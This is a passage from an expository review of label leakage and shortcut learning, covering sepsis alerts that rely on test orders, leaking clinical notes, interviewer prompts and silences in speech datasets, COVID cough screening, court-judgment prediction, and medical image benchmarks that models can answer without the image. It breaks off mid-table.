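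Now suppose doctors come to trust the alerts and, in half of these cases, wait for one before ordering a culture. No alert comes, because only an order triggers one. Early cultures fall to 40 and 45, the AUROC drops to about 0.68, and the model catches half as many cases. The share of correct alerts is still 47%, so a hospital that monitored only that figure would not notice the change. Real models have other inputs and would not fail so completely, but the part of their accuracy that comes from orders could be lost in the same way.

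Alerts can also lead staff to order more tests. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues imagine a doctor who orders a test for a dangerous condition and rules the condition out when the result is normal. A model that relies on the fact that the test was ordered still reports a high risk. If the doctor then orders more tests to explain the high risk, the new records no longer resemble the model's training data.

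With sepsis, extra tests and treatment can make a model look better than it is. An alert may prompt staff to take a culture and start antibiotics. If the patient's organs are failing for another reason, the case can then meet the Sepsis-3 definition, and the alert counts as correct because staff acted on it. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, since staff could see the new version's alerts. They found no change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which is reassuring about the new version. But the hospitals had previously used alerts from the first version, so the comparison cannot show how either version affected the label. This problem cannot have affected the results from Mass General Brigham and Tufts, where staff could not see the model's scores.

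### Help for staff who have not seen the patient

A model that only summarizes clinicians' concern can still help someone who is not yet aware of it. A doctor covering several wards at night has not examined most of the patients. By gathering signs of concern from hundreds of records, the model might show the doctor whom to visit first, even if the colleagues who ordered the tests were already worried about those patients.

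Agniel and colleagues defend the open use of such signals. They argue that a test ordered at 4 am reflects a physician's experience and intuition, which records seldom state elsewhere, and that researchers who treat the timing as noise discard information. For 127 of the 210 tests they studied in pairs, timing and results together predicted survival better than either alone.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues think these models could help hospitals plan staffing and beds, where managers need to know how ill the patients are as a group. They also suggest comparing a model of clinicians' actions with one that reads the patient's scans. If a doctor's orders after a lung scan suggest low risk but the scan model predicts high risk, either the doctor has missed something or the scan model is wrong, and someone should look again.

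These uses need their own tests. The sepsis evaluations measure how well scores predict sepsis, not whether a doctor on night duty makes better decisions with them. A fair test would compare the model with a list of patients who have had a culture or lactate order in the past few hours, which a hospital can produce without AI. That list would omit patients nobody has worried about yet, and a model that depends on orders would tend to miss them too.

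## Clinical notes, interviews and voice recordings

Doctors often write down their suspicions in clinical notes, which makes the notes a more direct cue than test orders. Interviews and voice recordings contain less obvious cues, such as an interviewer's choice of questions or the background noise in the room.

### How notes give away the answer

The discharge summary that doctors complete when a patient leaves hospital usually has a heading for the final diagnosis. A model that receives the whole summary can "predict" the diagnosis by reading what is under that heading. Deleting that section may not be enough, as the table's invented examples show for a patient with a pulmonary embolism (PE), a blood clot in the lung.

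| Part of the note | Invented wording | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis | "Pulmonary embolism" | The label |
| Assessment | "Likely PE, start heparin" | The doctor's conclusion |
| History, copied from another note | "Day 3 of treatment for PE" | The same conclusion under a different heading |
| Template | A blank form for scoring clot risk | That someone suspected a clot |

Doctors often start a new note by copying an old one, so a sentence from the assessment can end up in a section that seems unlikely to reveal the diagnosis. If staff use a template only for certain patients, its presence is informative, and its headings show what they suspected even if they leave it blank.

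*A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (2026) describes a filter that cuts off each discharge note at the first heading such as "Discharge Diagnosis" or "Discharge Condition". The filter keeps the "Brief Hospital Course", which summarises the whole stay, and the radiologists' impressions of scans. Either can name the diagnosis, so the filter does not suit a model that makes predictions when a patient arrives.

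Another option is to search for the answer itself. *VeriDx* (2026) uses a language model to check whether the first description of a patient directly states the confirmed diagnosis, and deletes any phrase that does. This can catch a copied sentence that a filter based on headings would miss, but it could still let through an indirect clue, such as "transferred for clot removal".

Removing words that state the answer sometimes makes little difference. *Language Models as Semantic Teachers* (2025) describes a model for medical sounds that learns partly from written reports. The researchers masked diagnoses and outcomes in the reports and trained the model again. Its scores changed by at most 0.007 on tasks that require predicting a number, and fell only slightly on tasks where the reports had overlapped with the label. The masked reports still described symptoms and findings, so this test covers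 only explicit statements of the answer.

### Admission notes rebuilt from discharge summaries

For *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration* (2021), van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues made admission notes from the discharge summaries of intensive care patients at a Boston hospital, because few real ones are public. With help from doctors, they kept only the sections whose contents staff would know when a patient arrived: the main complaint, present illness, medical history, medications on admission, allergies, physical examination, and family and social history. This left 48,745 notes of about 400 words each. Some still contained phrases such as "patient deceased", so the researchers added a filter for these when predicting death.

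The researchers' best general model had an AUROC of 0.84 for diagnoses, 0.88 for procedures, 0.84 for death in hospital and 0.73 for length of stay. They did not compare these scores with those of a model given the whole summary, so the experiment does not show how much the deleted passages would have added.

Most of the diagnoses the model had to predict were already in the notes, either because they were chronic, like diabetes, or because staff had identified them before the patient reached intensive care. The AUROC was 0.871 for diagnoses mentioned in the notes and 0.824 for the rest, so copying from the notes seems to explain only a small part of the score.

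The time of writing is harder to correct for. A doctor who finishes the history after the stay knows how the case ended. If the patient turned out to have a clot, the doctor may mention a recent long flight and leave out details that suggested another diagnosis. Deleting sections or words can't undo that selection. The phrases about death show that at least some of the "admission" sections included later information. A stricter test would use notes that the hospital saved on the day of admission.

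van Aken and colleagues also tested their models on 1,118 notes from another collection, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.82. This is weak evidence against leakage, because that collection also included discharge summaries. The five conditions to predict were high blood pressure, high cholesterol, coronary artery disease, diabetes and obesity, all of which doctors commonly list in a patient's history.

Doctors who reviewed 20 cases found that the model did not treat a temperature above 105°F (40.6°C) as a sign of higher risk. A model can evidently rank patients fairly well by risk of death while ignoring a life-threatening measurement.

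### Language models reading real charts

Researchers now also ask general-purpose language models to diagnose patients from hospital charts, a more realistic task than answering exam questions. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, the charts of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The model and two experienced physicians each listed possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's visit. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing their source.

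The table shows how often each list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it. The second column comes from the study's 2024 preprint, which describes the contents of the charts.

| Stage | Clinicians' judgements in the input | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Presumptive diagnosis, nurse's note | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor | Notes on medical decision making | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
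| Admission to a ward | Assessment and plan | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The charts therefore contained clinicians' reasoning at every stage, even triage. o1 scored about 14 percentage points lower with the triage information than with the admission notes, a difference of 11 patients. But the triage record also contained fewer test results, so the drop does not measure how much the model relied on the clinicians' conclusions. The methods describe no run with those conclusions removed.

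The two physicians read the same charts as o1, so the comparison is fair in that respect. o1 was right for nine more patients than the better physician at triage, and for two more at admission. Its lead was smallest when the written assessment was most complete, which is evidence against the idea that o1 was better only at copying that assessment. The comparison does not show how well o1 would do before anyone had formed an opinion. To find out, researchers could delete the presumptive diagnosis from the chart at triage. They could also grade the chart's own diagnosis in the same way, to measure how much o1 or a physician improves on it.

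*Performance evaluation of large language models in the diagnosis of emergency internal medicine diseases* compared five language models with 15 junior doctors on 154 patients from a hospital in Zhejiang, China. DeepSeek-V3 identified the main diagnosis in 90.0% of cases, and the doctors did so in 77.5%. If the case files included the treating doctor's assessment, DeepSeek-V3's score partly reflects that doctor's work.

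*VeriDx* reveals each case in steps. The model first assesses the patient from the cleaned description and chooses tests, then receives only the results that match its choices. This keeps it from inferring what the doctors suspected from the other tests they ordered. However, a model's score may stay flat between steps because the model uses new evidence badly, a problem that *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports in triage cases where information arrives in sequence. A small difference in scores between an early and a late cut-off therefore doesn't prove that the later notes contain no cues.

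### An interviewer's questions about depression

Doctors' questions can also reveal their conclusions. The DAIC-WOZ dataset contains 189 interviews in which people talk to Ellie, an animated character. A person in another room controls Ellie and chooses from 191 fixed prompts. Researchers use the interviews to train models that detect depression, with labels from a standard questionnaire.

Some developers had given their models Ellie's side of the conversation as well as the participant's, and reported better scores. In *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) trained two types of model on each side separately to find out why. They used Longformer, a language model that reads long texts in order, and a network that relies on keywords. The table gives their macro-F1 on 35 interviews, 12 of them with depressed participants. The number of correct answers is calculated from the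 published F1 scores for each class.

| Model | Participant's answers only | Ellie's prompts only |
|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 0.72 (26 of 35 correct) | 0.84 (30 of 35) |
| Keyword network | 0.85 (30 of 35) | 0.88 (31 of 35) |

The keyword network's advantage from using Ellie's prompts is only one interview. The more important result is that both models did so well without using anything the participant said. Combining the two keyword networks raised the score to 0.90, or 32 correct answers, the highest published for this dataset using text alone.

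The prompts reveal the label because Ellie's next question depends on the last answer. Ellie may ask many people whether they have ever been diagnosed with depression. If someone says yes, Ellie asks how long ago it was, whether they still go to therapy and, if not, why they stopped. In one interview, the keyword network based its answer on four of these follow-up questions and did not use the question about the diagnosis itself. The follow-up questions come late in the conversation, and Longformer scored 0.84 with only the second half of Ellie's prompts and 0.60 with only the first half.

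The cue would be available in practice if a clinic used the same script, but it would add little because the interviewer has just heard that the person has a history of depression. A model that uses only the participant's words can learn the same fact from the answer, so removing the interviewer's side does not completely remove this information.

A follow-up by several of the same researchers, *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026), makes the size of the effect less certain. The researchers had chosen each model's settings by its score on the same 35 interviews, which tends to inflate that score. When they then used the 47 interviews in the official test set, the keyword network scored only 0.62 with Ellie's prompts and 0.59 with the answers. Longformer did better with the answers (0.68) than with the prompts (0.53).

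The effect was much clearer in a set of 116 Italian interviews, where Longformer scored 0.98 at detecting depression with the interviewer's words and 0.79 with the participant's. The interviewers were told to say very little, and their most revealing prompts were about family, work and the past week. Clinicians had diagnosed the depressed participants, so the interviewers may have known who was a patient and spoken to them differently.

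This kind of leak can occur without a human interviewer's suspicion. In an extended version of DAIC-WOZ, a computer ran the interviews without human control. On its test set, Longformer scored 0.56 when given the computer's prompts and 0.40 when given the participants' answers.

### Alzheimer's disease in the silences

Even the parts of a recording without speech can reveal a diagnosis. The Pitt corpus is the largest public collection of recordings for research on detecting Alzheimer's disease. In it, people with and without the disease describe a drawing of a kitchen scene to an interviewer. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024), Liu, Feng and colleagues trained a speech network on this corpus, using one recording per person so that nobody appeared in both the training and test data.

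They also extracted the stretches without speech, joined them together and trained the network on the first 35 seconds. Long pauses can be a real sign of the disease, but joining the pauses hid how long each one lasted. They repeated the experiment with Mandarin recordings from a Shanghai hospital and with "cleaned" Pitt recordings, from which they had removed steady background noise and differences in volume. The table shows the share of correct answers.

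| Input | Pitt, original | Pitt, cleaned | Mandarin, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole recording | 97.2% | 82.0% | 81.0% |
| Participant's speech | 90.3% | 77.4% | 73.5% |
| Stretches without speech | 98.9% | 63.1% | 57.3% |

In the original Pitt recordings, the silences were more useful to the network than the speech. About 63% of the people had Alzheimer's disease, so a model could roughly match the 63.1% accuracy after cleaning by giving everyone the diagnosis. Cleaning hardly changed the result for whole Mandarin recordings (80.7%), which suggests that it destroyed little real evidence.

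In another test, Liu and colleagues trained the network only on participants' speech and then tested it on the interviewers' speech. It still identified the participant's diagnosis correctly 83.1% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Mandarin recordings. The researchers attribute this to background noise and other recording conditions. These would form a signature like those in medical images, but one that separates sick from healthy people within a single collection.

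The finding also casts doubt on earlier results. One team reported 94.2% accuracy on the original Pitt recordings, while four others that used cleaned versions reported between 73% and 79%. The noise alone could explain the whole gap, though a better model might account for some of it.

In *All I Hear is Noise*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) ran a similar test on other collections. They report weighted F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each class, weighted by class size. The table shows their results with features from the same type of speech network. Dysarthria is slurred or weak speech caused by poor muscle control.

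| Dataset | Condition | Speakers | Whole recording | Without speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria | 15 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Extended DAIC | Depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's | 112 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's | 37 | 0.74 | 0.46 |

Jouaiti and Ma conclude that silence often works as well as speech, but these figures are much weaker evidence than those for the Pitt corpus. They tested on about a fifth of the speakers, or about three people for TORGO. In the depression data, labelling everyone healthy would give a weighted F1 of about 0.66, so neither score of 0.74 is impressive. The silences in MDVR-KCL were useless with these features.

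The clearest result came from a fifth dataset, UCLASS, which contains only people who stutter, so there was no diagnosis to predict. From the stretches without speech, the model identified the recording site with a weighted F1 of 0.89. As with X-rays, such site cues could inflate a model's score on diagnosis if the share of patients differed between sites.

### COVID-19 from coughs and speech

During the pandemic, many researchers tried to detect COVID-19 from recordings that people could make on their phones. By July 2022, 93 papers had reported evidence that this might work, 44 of them with scores above 0.90. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on recordings from 67,842 people in the UK. All of them had taken a laboratory test, and 23,514 were infected.

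On a random split, the best model had an AUROC of 0.846 when people read out a sentence. However, most participants from the national testing service had taken a test because they felt ill. Among everyone in the study, 96% of infected people and 27% of the others reported symptoms. By the formula for a yes/no cue, knowing only whether someone had symptoms gives

AUROC = ½(1 + 0.96 − 0.27) = 0.845

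which is almost exactly the model's score. This doesn't prove that the model detected only symptoms, but it had no need to detect anything else.

The researchers then built a matched test set, with equal numbers of infected and uninfected people for each combination of age, gender and symptoms. The AUROC fell to 0.619, and training on matched data as well raised it only to 0.635. Matching on symptoms also removes real effects of the disease, such as a new cough, so 0.619 measures what the sound adds to facts a person can report, rather than everything the model could detect from the recordings.

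Some of the remaining 0.619 may come from cues that nobody documented, such as background noise or symptoms people did not mention. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers removed cases whose correct classification they attributed to such cues, and performance fell to about chance. But removing correct answers lowers any model's score, so this is weak evidence.

The study's 2022 preprint also compared the audio model with a simple model that used reported symptoms, age and gender. The test set was designed to resemble the general population, and 65% of infected people and 20% of the others in it had symptoms. With symptoms this common in each group, knowing only whether a person had any symptoms would give an AUROC of about 0.73. The audio model scored 0.733 and the symptom model 0.757. On recordings collected by a different team, the gap was wider, at 0.81 for symptoms and 0.68 for audio.

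Using audio and symptoms together gave 0.787, a small but statistically significant improvement over symptoms alone, so the paper's title slightly overstates the result. To judge whether the improvement would matter in practice, Coppock and colleagues estimated the benefit of the infections each method would prevent, minus the harm of isolating people unnecessarily. Whether the checklist or the combination did better depended on how common the infection was, how fast it was spreading and how much harm isolation caused.

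## Court records written after the decision

A published judgment resembles a discharge summary because its writers know, or have nearly settled, how the case ends. Researchers in legal judgment prediction, the field that tries to predict court decisions, still rely mostly on judgments because courts seldom release the claim forms, evidence and written arguments that came first.

Researchers usually leave out the verdict and give the model only the section that sets out the facts. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, argue that this section is no substitute for what people knew before the decision. Each side gives its own account and revises it as the case goes on, and witnesses may say something different at the hearing. If the facts are in dispute, the court decides which version to accept. The judgment then includes only the facts that matter under the legal rules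 the court considers relevant.

Suppose an employer says it warned a worker twice before dismissing her, and she says it never did. A lawyer advising her before the hearing has two conflicting accounts. If the tribunal believes the employer, the judgment may simply state that the employer warned her in March and again in May. That sentence settles the point the case depends on, even though it doesn't mention the outcome.

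The choice of facts can also hint at the result. Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, describe how the court may highlight what the national authorities failed to do when it finds against a state, and their efforts to comply when it finds for the state. Court staff draft the facts while the case is under way but finalise them only after the judges have decided.

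### Three tasks called prediction

In *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2023), Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols separate three tasks that researchers have all called prediction.

| Task | What the model reads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome identification | The whole judgment, including the verdict | Finding out whether a court ordered an eviction |
| Outcome-based categorisation | The judgment without the verdict | Sorting human rights judgments by their facts sections |
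| Outcome forecasting | Only material from before the decision | Estimating the result of a pending complaint |

Identification can be useful for gathering data. *Automatically Identifying Eviction Cases and Outcomes Within Case Law of Dutch Courts* describes an attempt to automate the collection of eviction data, which researchers had previously done by hand. Categorisation can help show which facts tend to go with which results. But only forecasting gives a client any information about a case that is still open.

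Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 English-language papers on predicting court decisions, published between 2014 and August 2023. Only 12 (7%) used data suitable for forecasting, and only seven of those used text. Three more might have qualified, but their data were private. The suitable studies reported scores between 56% and 79%, while some of the others reported more than 90%. These scores come from different courts and questions, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much unsuitable data inflates a score.

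According to the survey, most systems use the facts section and only some add the court's reasoning, so the usual fault is presenting categorisation as forecasting. Later accounts have oversimplified this finding. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, give the right count but explain that most papers "predict" a verdict from text that contains it, which would be identification. The 7% is the share of papers with suitable data, which Medvedeva and McBride judged from each paper's own description of its data. It does not measure how well the models worked.

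Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues report in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* that a 2016 study by Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues left some of the court's arguments in the model's input, including references to the outcome.

### Inadmissible cases at the European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. It rejects most of them as inadmissible, often because the applicant missed a deadline, and in those cases it never examines whether the state violated anyone's rights.

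Santosh and colleagues studied a dataset of about 11,000 cases. A model reads the facts of each case and predicts whether the court found a violation. The dataset's creators had labelled inadmissible cases "non-violation". The table compares the two classes in the training data.

| | Violation | Non-violation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 3,551 | 3,549 |
| Inadmissible cases | 0 | 2,608 |
| Average number of the first paragraph | 6.1 | 1.8 |
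| Cases containing the word "represented" | 17% | 68% |
| Average length in sentences | 55 | 35 |

Most of these differences come from the layout of the documents. In an admissible case, a section on procedure comes before the facts and gives the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. The dataset leaves that section out, so the facts start at a higher paragraph number. In an inadmissible case, the facts section opens with the same details, nearly always in a standard sentence about who represented the applicant. Inadmissible cases also tend to be shorter, because the court needs fewer facts to dismiss them.

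The text of the paper links "represented" to violations, but its own counts show the opposite, and so does its explanation of the standard sentence. The researchers also found that adding the word to the facts of a violation case flipped the models' predictions, which fits the counts. By the formula for a yes/no cue, using this one word to predict "non-violation" gives

AUROC = ½(1 + 0.68 − 0.17) = 0.755

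A model could do better still by combining all the clues to recognise inadmissible cases. If it identified every inadmissible case and predicted a violation in all the others, it would be right in 6,159 of the 7,100 training cases, or 87%, without considering any question of human rights.

The researchers' neural network had a macro-F1 of 0.812 on the test set. When they deleted the paragraph numbers from the test cases, it fell to 0.512, so the network had relied on them heavily. A network trained without the numbers scored 0.827, slightly more than the original. That score doesn't show that the second network had learned any law, because the standard sentence was still in the text and could identify the same inadmissible cases.

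Next, they used adversarial training, which penalises a network for retaining information about chosen cues. The cues were text length, the state accused and eight words, including "represented", "lawyer" and "national". Macro-F1 hardly changed, at 0.815.

A legal expert marked the paragraphs that pointed to a violation in 25 test cases, so that the researchers could check whether the networks now used relevant passages. The researchers then took the same number of paragraphs from each case, choosing those that had most influenced the network, and counted how many the expert had also marked. The overlap was 30% for the original network, 32% without paragraph numbers and 34% after adversarial training, compared with 28% for random choice. With standard errors of three to four points, the original network was no better than chance at finding the relevant paragraphs. The adversarially trained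 network was only a little better, although nobody had measured how often two experts would agree.

Researchers disagree about whether it is a fault for a model to rely on which state is accused. Santosh and colleagues consider the state's identity legally irrelevant, since a judge should not rule against a government because of its record in other cases. Medvedeva and colleagues keep place names in their forecasting data because some countries often violate particular rights and the judges know this. For someone estimating a complaint's chances, the state's record is available before the decision and may well be informative, but a court that used the same model to decide cases would be holding that record against the state.

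A newer version of the data, part of a collection of legal tests called LexGLUE, leaves out inadmissible cases and requires models to predict which articles of the Convention the state violated. This removes one shortcut but leaves another. In the training data, the court found a violation in 85% of the cases where the applicant invoked the right to a fair trial, compared with 31% for the ban on discrimination. A model can therefore do well by identifying which right is at issue and predicting that it was violated.

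Such a model would do badly on complaints that fail. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2022) reports a similar pattern in a leading model, which had an F1 of 0.75 on positive outcomes and 0.10 on negative ones, the latter worse than random guessing.

### Documents written before the judgment

The Strasbourg court also publishes some documents early enough to test forecasting. For roughly 15–20% of applications, it sends the government a summary of the applicant's account with questions to answer, often years before the judgment. Medvedeva and colleagues trained models on these "communicated cases" and on the facts sections published with the final decisions in the same cases. They tested the models on decisions from a later year than the training data.

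The table gives macro-F1 for two of their models, a simple classifier that weighs words and short phrases and a neural network called H-BERT.

| Year of decision | Phrases, final facts | Phrases, early summary | H-BERT, final facts | H-BERT, early summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 2017 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 2018 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 2019 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
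| 2020 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Medvedeva and McBride's survey quotes only H-BERT's 2019 scores of 0.92 on the final facts and 0.64 on the early summaries, the largest gap of the four years. In the previous three years, the gap was between 0.16 and 0.18. H-BERT beat the simple classifier on the final facts every year from 2016 to 2019, but it had almost no advantage on the early summaries. The additional patterns that the more powerful model picked up were therefore mostly in the text that the court finalised later.

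The 2020 results do not fit this pattern. Scores on the final facts fell sharply, and H-BERT did slightly better with the early summaries. The researchers looked for changes in the documents' length, vocabulary and format, the mix of states, and the court's policies, but found no explanation.

The researchers ruled out length as the reason for the gap in the other years. The final facts were slightly longer, at about 2,000 words against 1,800, so the researchers shortened them to match and reran the simple classifier. It scored 0.83 for 2019 and 0.77 for 2018, about the same as before. They conclude that the outcome influences how the court words the facts.

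That may be true, but part of the lost performance may also come from missing evidence. The early summary gives only the applicant's side, while the final facts include the government's reply. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) also point this out in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*.

Document layout could be another reason. Medvedeva and colleagues included complaints that the court had rejected as inadmissible on their merits, and counted them as non-violations. If the final facts for those complaints opened with the standard sentence about the applicant's lawyer, a model could have recognised them by that sentence. H-BERT was well placed to do so because it read only the beginnings of the first eight paragraphs, which the researchers say are mostly about procedure and the applicant. The early summaries are all the same type of document, so they would have lacked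 this clue.

Even so, the forecasts were better than chance. Tossing a coin would give a macro-F1 of about 0.50 on the 2019 cases, and all three models the researchers tested scored between 0.60 and 0.65 using the early summaries. Some of the same researchers built *JURI SAYS*, a website that publishes such forecasts alongside the court's eventual decisions. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing in Brussels, warns that these forecasts rest on only part of what the judges consider. The forecasts also come too late to help someone decide whether to complain to the court, because the summary is available only after the court takes up the case.

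### Statute numbers in the input

In some court datasets, the input text includes the label itself. In December 2025, Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues reported this fault in two popular datasets for predicting which laws apply to a case, in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*. One dataset, ILSI, has more than 66,000 cases from Indian courts, labelled with sections of the Indian Penal Code. The other uses the LexGLUE cases from the European Court of Human Rights, labelled with the articles that the applicant invoked.

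The researchers inspected random cases and found descriptions that named the sections or articles the model was supposed to predict. One Indian case description mentions that the police had registered offences under Sections 498A, 506B and 324, and two of these are among the three correct answers.

Pawar and colleagues replaced every number in the descriptions before training their own models. They didn't count how many cases had the problem or test the same model with the numbers left in, so the size of the effect is unknown. On the Indian data, the best macro-F1 they list from other teams is 0.389, compared with 0.355 for their own main model. They could not tell whether those teams had removed the numbers. If the teams had left them in, 0.389 is a low score for models that could have copied the answers, which suggests that many cases lack the numbers or that the numbers are often misleading,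 as Section 506B was.

The researchers argue that a real description written before the case reached court would never contain such numbers. In their own example, however, the police had already named the sections, which casts doubt on this claim. A lawyer could have that information in time, but would then have little need for a model to repeat it.

### 33,158 claims at the UK Employment Tribunal

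In July 2026, Watson and colleagues published the most direct test of revealing language in court records. The UK Employment Tribunal decides disputes between workers and employers, and one judgment often settles several claims, such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages. The researchers took 33,158 claims from 13,253 of its judgments and trained models to predict whether the worker won, lost or got some other result, such as permission to continue to a further hearing.

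For each claim, the models received a description, usually a few words long, and a summary of the case facts averaging about 80 tokens (words or parts of words), but not the judgment itself. Language models had produced both texts from the judgments. The instructions for the summaries were designed to exclude the outcome.

A language model also labelled the 32,030 training claims. A human expert with access to the full judgments labelled the 1,128 test claims, and the two sets came from different judgments. Two PhD students specialising in employment law then read the same descriptions and summaries as the models, predicted the outcomes and marked any text that gave the result away. At least one of them found such text in 289 test claims (26%), despite the instructions to leave it out.

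The best simple model used 5,000 common three-word phrases as input. To find the revealing ones, the researchers used DeepSeek, a language model, to classify each phrase, without giving it information about how the simple model used them. DeepSeek selected 200, including "claimant failed to" and "sought to amend". The researchers then ran three experiments with these phrases.

| Model or reader | Macro-F1 |
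|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 0.623 |
| The 200 revealing phrases only | 0.561 |
| Trained on all phrases, with the 200 masked in the test | 0.609 |
| Retrained without the 200 | 0.616 |
| DeepSeek with five solved examples | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek without examples | 0.47 |
| Law PhD students | About 0.51 |

A model using 4% of the phrases came fairly close to the full score and did better than the PhD students. Most of the standard models also scored higher on the claims where a student had noticed revealing text. The exception was a model that used only single words and so could not recognise an expression such as "judgment for claimant".

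The comparison with the students is less impressive than it looks. Their instructions suggested spending about a minute and a half on each claim, and the students had no set of 32,030 solved examples from which to learn how often each type of claim succeeds. The "other" results also account for a third of the macro-F1 but only 12% of the claims. Steffek (2026) reports in *AI-based Court Outcome Prediction* that, in an earlier study of whole tribunal cases, human experts beat the models on clear wins and losses, while the models did better on mixed and other results.

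Public judgments might also have been in DeepSeek's training data, so the model could have memorized some outcomes. Watson and colleagues raise this concern, but DeepSeek's low scores suggest that memorization helped little here.

### Whether useful evidence survives

Watson and colleagues conclude that models can extract useful legal signals without the revealing phrases, because retraining after removing them lowered performance by less than 0.01. Steffek, a member of the team, goes further in his slides, writing that "Shortcut learning can be remedied". The experiment supports the narrower claim that a model can perform almost as well without these 200 phrases.

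It is uncertain how well the list captures revealing language. A law professor and a law PhD candidate checked 30 phrases, 20 of which DeepSeek had called revealing, and agreed with each other on 73% of them. The candidate agreed with DeepSeek on 67% of the 30 phrases and the professor on 53%. Calling every phrase revealing would also have produced 67% agreement with DeepSeek.

Some listed phrases may be legitimate evidence. The model treated "unauthorised deduction from" as a strong sign of a win, but the phrase is also part of the usual name for a claim over unpaid wages. A lawyer knows the type of claim before the hearing, so if such claims often succeed, a forecast should take that into account.

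The list also seems to help with claims in which neither student saw a giveaway. A model that got all 289 marked claims right and guessed between a win and a loss for the rest would have a macro-F1 of about 0.53, assuming the dataset's overall mix of outcomes. The model with only 200 phrases scored 0.561, and it is unlikely to have been perfect on the marked claims. Either the phrases include ordinary information about the claims, or the students missed subtler traces of the result, or both.

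The small loss after retraining does not show that the model has stopped relying on clues to the outcome. In the Strasbourg data, a network trained without paragraph numbers recovered its full score, but the text still contained an obvious clue to inadmissible cases. The tribunal summaries could contain similar substitutes. A model that can no longer use "claimant failed to" might learn from other expressions of disbelief, or from a summary mentioning only the employer's reasons.

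Clues can also be habits of style, which are much harder to see than a phrase and which a list of revealing phrases would miss. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge is Power*, found that the words and symbols with the most influence on a leading legal model were mainly punctuation marks and function words, such as "the" and "of". In one example, changing a few characters reversed the model's prediction without significantly changing the text's meaning.

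The labels create another problem, similar to the one with inadmissible cases. The tribunal dataset counts claims that the worker withdrew or settled as losses, along with those the tribunal rejected. A model could identify some withdrawn or settled claims from signs of how the case proceeded, without learning anything about the strength of the claim. Counting settlements as losses may also misrepresent the outcome, since some workers may have settled for a good sum.

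Testing the models on documents from before the hearing would give a much clearer answer. For the Employment Tribunal, these would be the worker's claim form and the employer's response, which researchers can rarely obtain. Medvedeva and McBride suggest collecting documents from pending cases, recording the models' forecasts and waiting for the judgments. A high score could not then come from the wording of the judgment, because it would not have been written when the forecast was made. A low score could still mean that the early documents lack evidence that emerges at the hearing.

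## General-purpose models that answer medical questions without the evidence

Exam questions, like court summaries, can give away their answers. This matters because developers often use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, to demonstrate the medical ability of general-purpose models such as GPT-5. Many of these questions combine a real patient's scan or photograph with a short text and a list of possible answers. If a model can pick the right answer without seeing the image, its score doesn't show that it can interpret the image.

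### How a question gives away its answer

Suppose an invented question pairs a photograph of a rash with text about a hiker who found a tick on her leg two weeks ago, and the options are measles, Lyme disease, shingles and psoriasis. Ticks and Lyme disease appear together so often in medical writing that a model hardly needs the photograph. The options can also help, for instance if the question's writer described the right answer in more detail than the wrong ones. If the question is on the internet, the model may have memorised it with its answer during training.

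Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, measured how the wording of answer options affects accuracy. They took 306 questions whose right option was clearly longer or more specific than the others, and had a language model edit the options to remove the difference while keeping the picture and the right answer the same. Accuracy fell by an average of 6.6 percentage points across 17 model configurations. It fell by 3.5 points when they removed words such as "always" that made wrong options implausible. The edits may also have made some wrong options more convincing, so length and wording may not explain the whole loss.

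The researchers also trained a program to choose answers using the options and the name of the dataset, without the question or the picture. On questions from the medical journal JAMA, it was right 51.7% of the time, about twice the rate of random guessing.

### Taking away the image

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) stress-tested six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2. They used six medical benchmarks, but made most of their alterations to picture quizzes from JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM). Topol (2026), a co-author of the journal version, announced its publication in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026.

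The researchers first removed the images from 743 NEJM questions and 1,141 JAMA questions. They then looked separately at 175 NEJM questions that clinicians judged unanswerable without the image. Some of these consist of little more than "What is the diagnosis?" The table shows the preprint's percentages of correct answers with and without the image.

| Model | NEJM, with | NEJM, without | JAMA, with | JAMA, without | The 175, with | The 175, without |
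|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
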